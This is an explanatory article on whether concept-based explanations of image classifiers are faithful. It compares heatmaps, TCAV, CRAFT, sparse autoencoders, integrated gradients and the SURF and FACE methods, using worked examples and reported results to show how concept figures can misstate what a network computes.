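# Faithful pictures of the concepts an image model uses, and how to present them in the main text of a paper

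## What a picture of a concept claims, and when the claim is faithful

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "school bus" or "shovel". Almost all classifiers in use are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until the scores come out right, so nobody writes rules for telling a zebra from a horse, and the numbers have no labels. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes with these numbers. It often produces annotated pictures, such as a bus with coloured patches over its wheels and a caption stating that the network found the concept "wheel" there and relied on it. Such a picture is easy to read, but it contains several claims about the network's arithmetic that a reader cannot check by looking at it.

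### From pixels to a score

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 positions with three colour values each. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, the first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights and adds the products, so the result is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern. A rule called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, and pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Near the end, the grid may have only 14 by 14 positions, with a few hundred numbers at each. The numbers these layers produce are the network's activations. The last layers combine them into one raw score per class, called a logit,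 and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities.

A vision transformer divides the picture into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its attention layers add information from every other patch to each patch's list, so by the upper layers a patch's list may describe something on the other side of the picture. An extra list, called the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information for the model's decision.

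### Heatmaps and what they leave out

The simplest picture of a decision is a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which gives each pixel an importance value and shows it as colour over the photograph. One simple method takes the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, which measures how fast the score for class $k$ would change if the pixel at position $(a,b)$ changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods for convolutional networks, uses the grid of values that each filter produces at a late layer. It multiplies each grid by a single number, the average derivative of the logit with respect to the values in that grid. It then adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

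Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use a bird, the northern flicker, to show the limits of an ordinary heatmap. The heatmap for the correct prediction covers the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered, and heatmaps for other species also nearly always fall on the head or upper body. When Achtibat and colleagues split the same prediction by internal pattern, they found patterns on the head that they named "red spot" and "black eyes", but the most relevant pattern was a dotted texture on the torso.

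*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) all start from the complaint that a heatmap shows where a model looks but not what it sees there. In literal terms, the heatmap shows which pixels influence the score but not which internal patterns respond to those pixels.

### Concepts as directions

The activations at one position of one layer form a vector of $d$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. A concept is a pattern in these activations that a method singles out, usually as a direction in that space. People may or may not be able to name it. The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that networks store concepts as directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas,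 2025) cites the success of linear probes as the main support for this hypothesis. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on a network's activations, and it can solve recognition tasks. This is good evidence that the information lies along a direction, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses that direction to read the information.

One way to find a concept's direction is to use labelled examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected pictures of a concept such as "striped", added a set of random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the concept's direction, which they called a concept activation vector. For some concepts, they used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

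Matrix factorisation needs no labels. It stacks the activations of many images or image crops into a table $A$ and approximates it as a product, $A \approx ZD$, where each row of $D$ is a concept direction and $Z$ gives the amount of each concept in each image or crop. In the non-negative version, $Z$ and $D$ have no negative entries, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does a similar job with a much longer list of concepts. In the version that Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe, it computes concept values $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d))$ from an activation vector $h$ and rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from them. Training minimises

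$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, so only a few concepts stay active for any one patch. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that most label-free methods solve the same factorisation and differ only in the constraints they add.

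Concept extraction methods usually aim to reconstruct the activations, although Doumanoglou and colleagues' search also uses the network's own weights. Because the reconstruction objective doesn't include the logit, a direction can be clear and easy to name yet have no effect on the prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) therefore treats finding concepts and scoring their importance as separate steps.

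### Activation, contribution and the map

A concept figure can show any of three quantities, and they look much the same on the page.

Concept activation is how strongly a concept is present in the model's internal representation of an image. Each position in the layer has its own value, and the grid of these values is the concept's activation map. When a figure gives one activation per image, that number is a summary of the grid, such as its sum or maximum. Concept contribution, also called concept importance, is how much the concept adds to or subtracts from one of the model's outputs, such as the logit for "school bus". A concept map is the size of the image and assigns each pixel or patch a share of either the activation or the contribution, so each concept has two different maps.

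In the simplest case a fixed weight connects the concept to the logit, and the contribution is the activation times the weight. Take two concepts:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Together, concepts A and B add 7 to the logit. Setting A's activation to zero lowers the logit by 1, and setting B's to zero lowers it by 6. A figure that ranks concepts by activation puts A first, with a bar five times as long as B's. Every number in that figure is correct, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the network decided mainly because of A.

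The arithmetic is this simple only where everything after the concept layer is linear. Elsewhere the weight varies from image to image, and researchers have to estimate it. Doumanoglou and colleagues separate a concept's presence from its influence by learning two directions per concept. They use the network's activations along the first direction to locate the concept, and shift the activations along the second to see how the output responds. The concept's contribution at a patch is then its local strength multiplied by a coefficient that ties it to the class.

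In real networks, a concept can be active yet have little consistent influence on the output. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 concepts from a late layer of a deepfake detector, a classifier that separates genuine faces from manipulated ones. One concept, labelled "background", was active in every image, genuine or fake. They measured how consistently the output moved when they shifted the activations along each concept, on a scale from −1 to 1. The background concept scored 0.03 for the class "fake" and −0.13 for "real". A concept on the mouth was active in only 13% of the genuine test images, yet it scored 0.97 for "fake". Ranking concepts by how often they fire would place the background concept far above the mouth concept. A score near zero means that a concept has no consistent effect on the output, though it might still push the logit one way or the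 other in a single image.

Activation and contribution can also differ from patch to patch. Suppose one patch supplies 1.5 of concept B's activation of 2 and another supplies the remaining 0.5. If concept B has a single weight of 3 across the whole picture, the patches contribute 4.5 and 1.5, so the contribution map is the activation map multiplied by 3. But later layers often weight positions differently. The two maps then have different shapes, and a patch can activate the concept strongly yet contribute nothing.

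Completeness is the property that the parts of an explanation add up exactly to the number being explained. In the example, 1 and 6 make 7. For pixels, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score $f(x)$ back through the network and ends with pixel scores $R_p$ that satisfy

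$$\sum_p R_p = f(x),$$

while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built a network in which both sums hold, concepts to logit and pixels to concept. Where the concepts do not account for the whole logit, a figure can show the remainder, as Vanian and colleagues do with a separate bar for the part that no concept explains. Completeness rules out a hidden remainder. It does not show that the split is right, since an explanation that credited A with 6 and B with 1 would also add up to 7.

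### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's actual computation. It differs from plausibility, which is how right the explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the model did. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful heatmap to mark all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

The standard argument for distinguishing the two properties comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). The paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to image models. In its example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

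People cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already understood how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model decided.

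Some image research judges whether a heatmap is faithful by its overlap with the region where a person expects the evidence. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that such scores measure agreement with an annotation rather than faithfulness. Its example is a set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from information outside the tumour. If a classifier uses that information, a heatmap confined to the tumour will look right to a radiologist but misrepresent what the classifier relies on.

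Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Because an explanation only approximates the computation, it loses information, and one can always find an input where the two don't match. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also note that every heatmap relies on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails in a network that responds only to an eye and a beak together, where no way of dividing the credit between them is fully correct.

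Because a map ranks pixels or concepts, it implies predictions about the model that one can test without relying on people's opinions. A deletion test removes pixels or concepts in order of score, highest first, and records how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input, adds them back in the same order, and records how fast the output recovers.

### A map that looks right and a map that looks odd

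Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They took a standard convolutional network and trained it with the weights connecting the lower part of its last grid to the decision layers fixed at zero. The lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, therefore had no effect on any score. The network remained realistic, with the right class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the block. They then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the part the classifier cannot use.

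Grad-CAM also coloured the animal in the dead zone. The test divided the map's strength inside the dead zone by its strength over the whole image (both as root sums of squares). Grad-CAM averaged about 22% on both sets, where a uniformly bright map would score about 49% and a correct one zero. Grad-CAM multiplies each filter's whole grid by one number, so a filter that responds to fur gets the same weight everywhere, including in places that the later layers don't use. The result looks excellent to a reader, because the classifier outputs "dog" and the map covers both dogs. Six of the seven other methods tested failed in the same way. HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, scored zero, but it also blanked out 61% of the image, well over the 24% that the network could not use.

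Lapuschkin and colleagues found the opposite case, in which a heatmap looked wrong but accurately revealed a fault in the classifier. The classifier, a Fisher vector model (an older technique, not a neural network), did well at recognising horses in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For certain horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner instead of the animal. That corner held a small line of text naming the photograph's source, and about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped markedly, while the answer of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

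### Where a concept picture can lose its faithfulness

Both of those cases involve a single heatmap. A concept picture takes more steps to make, and it can go wrong at any of four points.

1. Concept to output. The concept is present, but the figure overstates or misjudges what it does to the prediction, as in the ranking that puts A before B. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this link with a surrogate, a simple rule that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. Many visually compelling concept explanations did badly.

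2. Pixels to concept. The position where a concept's activation peaks need not be the part of the picture that caused it. Han and colleagues describe an SAE concept they call "Despair", whose highest value in one image falls on a patch of bare floor. Tracing the activation back to the input led to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The part of the input that in fact influences an activation is its effective receptive field. In one upper layer of the transformer they studied, about 14 of the first 100 concepts had peaks that did not match it, by the researchers' own manual count.

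3. Numbers to colours. If the plotting code stretches every map to its own maximum, concept A with its contribution of 1 and concept B with its contribution of 6 both reach the same bright red. Elisha and colleagues avoid one form of this by dividing each concept's activation map by a fixed reference value for that concept, so that brightness stays comparable between images.

4. Chosen examples to the general claim. Authors usually name a concept after viewing the few images that activate it most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of SAE concepts that respond to nearly the same images and regions and yet encode different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. They also gave a language model the top images for a concept and asked which of two new bird photographs would activate it more. It was right 66.3% of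 the time on one data set, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing the examples by activation adds a further difficulty, which Achtibat and colleagues raise: the images that excite a concept most are not always those in which the model makes use of it.

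## Scoring how much each concept contributes, and testing the scores

Concept figures usually show a number or bar beside each picture, and readers take it to be the amount the concept contributes to the prediction. If everything after the concept layer is linear, this contribution has an exact value. In the earlier example, concept A adds 1 to the logit and concept B adds 6. Many published figures show a different quantity, such as a fraction of images or a share of variance, which readers cannot convert into the contribution.

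All the methods below split the network at one layer. The part before the split turns an image into an activation vector $a$, and the part after it, $g_k$, turns $a$ into the logit for class $k$. The activation vector is roughly $zD=\sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_1,\dots,d_r$ are the concept directions (the rows of the table $D$) and $z_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the image. A contribution score describes how the output of $g_k$ depends on the amounts $z_i$.

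### TCAV: the slope along a concept

The method of Kim and colleagues, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), takes a trained classifier, a layer, a class and a concept direction $v$ learned from example pictures. An analyst can choose the concept long after training. For each image $x$, TCAV computes the directional derivative

$$S_k(x)=\nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot v ,$$

which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations move slightly along $v$. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images $X_k$ in which this slope is positive:

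$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that in 90% of the zebra pictures, a little more of the striped direction would raise the zebra logit.

The score uses only the sign of the slope, not its size. Concepts A and B have weights of 0.1 and 3, both positive in every image, so both get a TCAV score of 1. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Visual-TCAV* that "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for a golf ball even if one contributes far more. The slope also doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept is in the picture. Fel and colleagues warn that neural network gradients are noisy, and more so the further the chosen layer is from the output. TCAV is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a concept raises or lowers the model's score for a class across many images, but a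 poor way to set the bar lengths in a chart of how much each concept contributes.

### CRAFT: a share of the variance

CRAFT finds its concepts without labels. Fel and colleagues gather the images that the network assigns to a class, including the wrongly assigned ones, because leaving out the mistakes would hide the network's biases. They cut these images into crops, run the crops through the first part of the network and average each filter's values over all positions. The resulting activations form a table $A$, with one row per crop, which they factorise by solving

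$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-ZD\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. For a new image they keep $D$ fixed and solve the same problem for that image's amounts $z$ alone. If a concept looks like a jumble, they take the 10% of crops that contain most of it and factorise again at an earlier layer, which splits it into narrower concepts. CRAFT can also trace the amounts back to pixels, but its importance score does not need that step.

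The score comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output varies when its inputs vary. CRAFT multiplies each amount $z_i$ by a random number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the logit $Y=g_k((z\odot m)D)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After many draws, it estimates the total Sobol index of concept $i$:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{m_i}(Y\mid m_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

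Here $m_{\sim i}$ stands for every multiplier except the $i$-th. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. The index therefore includes the concept's own effect and all its interactions with other concepts.

In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) classifies a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. Over more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

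A Sobol index measures a concept's share of the logit's variance, which can differ from its share of the logit. With a linear last step, the logit for the example is $Y=1\cdot m_A+6\cdot m_B$, so A and B contribute shares of 0.14 and 0.86. Their Sobol indices are $1/37\approx 0.03$ and $36/37\approx 0.97$, because the variance of each term grows with the square of its coefficient. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 6 would get the same index as B. A bar chart of Sobol indices therefore exaggerates the leading concept's share and can mix evidence for the class with evidence against it.

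### Integrated gradients and Visual-TCAV

A slope at a single point misleads where the logit has levelled off. Suppose a logit rises by 5 for each unit of a concept until the amount reaches 1, and then stays flat. In an image with an amount of 2 the slope is zero, although removing the concept would lower the logit by 5. Integrated gradients, which researchers first used on pixels, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual values. With activations as the input and zeros as the baseline, the attribution of activation $a_j$ is

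$$I_j=a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_j}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 5 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope, 2.5, times the amount, 2, gives the correct score of 5. The method is complete, meaning that the $I_j$ add up to $g_k(a)-g_k(0)$.

De Santis and colleagues combine this formula with concepts that a user defines by examples, typically 30 pictures from a search engine. They subtract the average activations of random pictures from those of the concept pictures and average over positions, which leaves one weight $w_j$ per filter. A weighted sum of the filters' grids, with negative values set to zero, gives a concept map $M$, which they scale to run from 0 to 1. They then compute integrated gradients for every filter $j$ and position $p$, drop the negative values and rescale the rest to get $I'_{p,j}$. For the class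 whose logit gained most over the baseline, the rescaled values add up to 1. The concept's score for the class is

$$\sum_p M_p \sum_j w_j\, I'_{p,j},$$

with the $w_j$ also scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The result is a number for one image and one class, which TCAV cannot provide. Averaging it over a few hundred images gives a score for the whole class. De Santis and colleagues also report that the method came closer than TCAV to the known answer in a controlled experiment. But the steps added to integrated gradients remove its completeness. They discard evidence against the class, and they can count the same filters at the same positions toward both "car" and "wheel", so the scores of several concepts may add up to more than the total. De Santis and colleagues warn readers not to add them up.

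### Why the last layer is a special case

The formula for integrated gradients can take inputs other than pixels or single activations. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, a second paper led by CRAFT's first author, extends this to pixel attribution methods in general. It treats the concept amounts $z$ as the input and $g_k(zD)$ as the model, so every pixel method can score concepts. TCAV's derivative and CRAFT's Sobol index are two cases, and the paper derives seven more. Occlusion sets one concept's amount to zero and records the drop in the logit. Gradient times input multiplies the logit's slope with respect to a concept's amount by that amount. RISE averages the logit over random masks that leave the concept in place.

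The paper then looks at the penultimate layer, the one just before the logits. There the logit is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, $g_k(a)=w_k\cdot a+b_k$, and substituting $zD$ for $a$ gives

$$g_k(zD)=b_k+\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot w_k).$$

Each concept now has a single natural contribution, its amount $z_i$ times the fixed weight $d_i\cdot w_k$. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients all return exactly this number. The paper's appendix gives integrated gradients an extra factor of one half, which contradicts completeness but doesn't change the ranking. RISE returns half the contribution plus a constant that is the same for every concept. The methods that use only the gradient do worse. Plain saliency gives the weight without the amount, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, gives every concept a score of zero because the gradient of a linear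 function is constant.

| Score in the penultimate layer | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |
| Sobol index | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients | 1 | 6 |

The paper uses the linear formula to prove that occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE get the best possible results on three tests. The first two are deletion and insertion of concepts. Removing any $n$ concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so any method that ranks concepts by contribution gets the largest possible drop by removing its top $n$. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the group's total score. All four methods reach a correlation of exactly 1. The Sobol index is not among these methods because it would rank a concept with a large negative contribution near the top,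 and removing that concept would raise the logit.

The proof needs the linear formula, and the paper states that the result holds for the penultimate layer only. Before that layer, a concept's effect depends on which other concepts are present. Take a logit that needs an eye and a beak together, $g=4\,z_1z_2$, in an image with one unit of each, so that the logit is 4. The common rules then disagree:

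| Rule | Eye | Beak | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the concept to an empty input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion: remove it from the full input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Integrated gradients gets the total right by splitting the credit evenly, but the even split is a convention that nothing in the function itself favours. With more concepts, removing them in order of individual score may also miss the group whose removal would hurt most. The paper tested eight scoring methods at four depths of a ResNet-50, and the deletion, insertion and correlation results improved towards the end of the network. They therefore give less support for scoring concepts from earlier layers, such as edges and textures.

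### The scores describe a rebuilt network

The scores for factorised concepts are also limited, even in the linear case, because they explain the logit that the network would produce from the rebuilt activations $zD$, and the rebuilding loses information. In the tests of *A Holistic Approach*, non-negative factorisation of a ResNet-50's last layer had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57. If the network's real logit were 9 and the rebuilt activations gave 7, contributions of 1 and 6 would add up to the rebuilt logit but fall 2 short of the real one.

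Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate the two sources of error. Let $f$ be the network's logit, $f_A$ the logit from the rebuilt activations, and $f_\varphi$ the sum of the concept scores plus the logit of an input without concepts. If $\|\cdot\|$ is the root mean square difference over a set of images, then

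$$\|f-f_\varphi\|\ \le\ \|f-f_A\|+\|f_A-f_\varphi\| .$$

The first term on the right is the loss from rebuilding, and the second is the amount by which the scores fail to add up. When both the rebuilding step and the rest of the network are linear (up to a constant), insertion, occlusion and gradient times input give identical scores and the second term is zero. The first term is then at most the reconstruction error times $L$, the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify a change in its input. For a single logit in the last layer, $L$ is the length of the weight vector $w_k$.

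They checked this on a ResNet-50 with five methods for finding concepts and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. For the four methods with linear rebuilding, the scores added up correctly to within rounding error. Before the final layer, the loss from rebuilding was about a quarter of its theoretical limit, mainly because most of the lost information lay in directions that barely affect the output. For the method with non-linear rebuilding, the guaranteed error limit still held, but it was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the real error, so it provides almost no information about a particular figure.

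The same paper describes how ICE, a 2021 method that also uses non-negative factorisation, avoids much of the confusion by printing the concept's amount, its weight for the class and the product of the two. A reader can check the multiplication and see whether a long bar comes from a large amount or a large weight.

Authors also have to say whether a score describes one image or a whole class. CRAFT's indices summarise a class, which can hide differences in how the network treats individual images. *A Holistic Approach* scores each image separately and then counts how often each concept ranks first. For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the images. The concept of a pile of round yellow objects ranked first in far fewer, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly. The top-ranked concepts also helped explain mistakes, such as an orange that the network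 classified as a lemon because of its peel.

### Removing concepts as a test

Most authors test their scores by concept deletion, setting the concepts' amounts to zero in order of score and rebuilding the activations each time. A steep fall in the output counts as evidence that the ranking is faithful. *A Holistic Approach* reports the area under the falling curve, where lower is better, while *FACE*, a 2025 method described below, reports the area above it, where higher is better. Kumar and Ahuja list tests that remove a concept by painting its pixels grey, filling them in with plausible content, masking them, setting some of the network's weights to zero, or setting the concept's amount to zero. Nearly every new method came with its own test, and nobody had compared the tests.

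Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness, partly because it is unclear what removing a concept means. Setting a concept's amount to zero should remove the whole concept and leave the others unchanged. If one concept responds to tyres and another to hubcaps, though, zeroing "tyre" leaves much of the evidence for a wheel in place, so the output hardly changes and the score for "tyre" looks too high. It would be better to average the output over all the values the concept could plausibly take given the rest of the image, but this requires a lot of computation in many dimensions.

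Their other objection is that the altered activations may be unrealistic. There may be no photograph that produces the activations of a bus with its wheels subtracted and everything else unchanged. A non-linear network can behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and if it does, the drop in the logit reflects the strange input as well as the missing concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on pixel explanations in which researchers exploited this weakness by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The explanations then failed to show that the model depended on features it should not have used.

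This second objection applies fully to pixels and earlier layers. It matters less in the penultimate layer, where the logit is a linear function of the activations, whether or not they are realistic, so removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its contribution. In the last layer, deletion has a different weakness because it uses only the order of the scores. The test result would be the same if a figure listed B's contribution as 600 instead of 6.

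### SURF: predicting the output from the figure

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative is SURF (surrogate faithfulness). Its surrogate multiplies each concept's amount by its importance and adds the products:

$$\hat y_k=\sum_i \alpha_{k,i}\,P_{k,i}(a).$$

$P_{k,i}(a)$ is the amount of the $i$-th concept for class $k$, as computed by the method under test, and $\alpha_{k,i}$ is the importance the method assigns to it. The surrogate has no trainable parameters. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be this simple because it stands for the calculation readers have to do in their heads. If the concepts predict the output only after a complicated further step, readers still don't know how the network produced that output.

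SURF compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's over $N$ images and all $C$ classes, once for logits and once for probabilities:

$$E_{\text{logit}}=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_k|y_k-\hat y_k|,\qquad E_{\text{prob}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_k|p_k-\hat p_k| .$$

The probability error ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives "bus" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3 even though both rank "bus" first. The logit and probability errors complement each other. Logits have no fixed scale, and averaging over all classes dilutes errors on the predicted class. Probabilities are easy to interpret, but errors on unlikely classes barely affect them.

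Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. They took a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes and built a perfect explanation from its last layer, using each class's weight vector as the concept direction and the vector's length as the importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and later randomized the directions as well. If the measure is sound, its scores should get worse when an explanation becomes random.

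ICE's older measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs them through the network's own last layer. It doesn't use the importances, so it still gave a perfect faithfulness score when they were random. SURF's probability error, by contrast, rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. The measure from ConceptSHAP, a 2020 method, trains a small network to rebuild the activations. In one version, this surrogate matched the top class 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the fully random one. A surrogate with a million trainable parameters can evidently learn the task whatever concepts it receives.

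The test also shows that agreement on the top class is weak evidence that the importances are correct. With correct directions but random importances, SURF's surrogate still matched the network's top class in 97.5% of images.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, giving each five concepts per output. MCD represents a concept by several directions at once, HU-MCD is a variant that finds concepts in segmented parts of images, and CDISCO combines another kind of matrix factorisation with gradients. These are the results for the same ResNet-50:

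| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Top class matched | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

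CRAFT matches the top class 90.6% of the time, but its probability error is close to that of a fully random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. The SAE's lead also depends on the network. In their supplementary tests, the SAE's probability error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11, an older architecture, where it matched the top class only 62.4% of the time. The SAE was still the best method on both.

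### What a bad SURF score means

Part of CRAFT's error probably comes from mismatched units. SURF multiplies CRAFT's amounts by its Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. For concepts A and B this gives $10\times0.03+2\times0.97\approx2.2$, where the true logit is 7. When all the logits are too small, the probabilities become nearly equal. If the network usually gives its top class a probability of about 0.89, a surrogate that gave all 101 classes equal probability would have an error of about 0.88, close to the errors of CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and the random explanations. In fairness to Fel and colleagues, they never offered the indices as multipliers.

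Units cannot fully explain CRAFT's poor result. Rescaling all the logits by one positive factor would not change their order, yet CRAFT's rank correlation with the network's outputs is only 0.068. Kumar and Ahuja explain that CRAFT, ICE and several other methods learn a separate set of concepts for each class from images of that class. SURF then uses the piano concepts to predict the piano logit of a bus photograph, which they were not trained to do. The SAE learns one list of concepts for all classes, which in this benchmark had 505 concepts with five active at a time. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the purpose of the figure. Explaining why "bus" beat "truck" requires concepts that work for both classes, but explaining only what raised the bus logit does not.

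Developers of other methods may also dispute the demand for linearity, since an explanation could be useful without predicting the output by a weighted sum. But readers who see a row of bars are likely to compare their lengths and add them up, so an author who prints bars has some duty to say when they don't add. SURF also penalises a hidden residual. MCD can reproduce the logit exactly if it keeps a residual that nobody can interpret, but Kumar and Ahuja set that residual to zero because the reader never sees it.

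Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF works only on the final layer, because the network itself is linear there. Five concepts per output is also a strict limit, since CRAFT normally uses 25. When Kumar and Ahuja raised the limit, however, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. The HU-MCD paper had claimed, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, but under SURF this was true only for small numbers of concepts.

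### Training concepts to preserve the output

If concepts lose the prediction because training never asked for it, the obvious remedy is to change the training. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a term to CRAFT's factorisation:

$$\min_{Z\ge0,\;D\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|A-ZD\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(ZD)\big).$$

$p(A)$ and $p(ZD)$ are the class probabilities that the network computes from the original and the rebuilt activations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts relative to the reconstruction.

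To show the need for the extra term, Bhusal and colleagues took images that a ResNet-34 classifies correctly and replaced the activations with rebuilt ones. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%, while with FACE's it stayed at 100% for every class in the comparison. On images from ImageNet, a large public collection, ICE rebuilt the activations most accurately, with an error of 0.296 against FACE's 0.497, but preserved the predictions worst, with a divergence of 0.359 against FACE's 0.220. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a small reconstruction error gives no control over the predictions. That is too strong for any particular network, since Kůr and colleagues' bound limits the change in the logits, but the limit can be loose enough to allow errors like those on "train".

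FACE also changes which concept ranks highest. For "rabbit", the top concept was the head with CRAFT and the fur on the body with FACE. In the deletion test on ImageNet, where higher is better, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. Faithfulness dropped sharply on both ImageNet and a second collection of everyday scenes once $\lambda$, the weight on the prediction, reached about 1,000.

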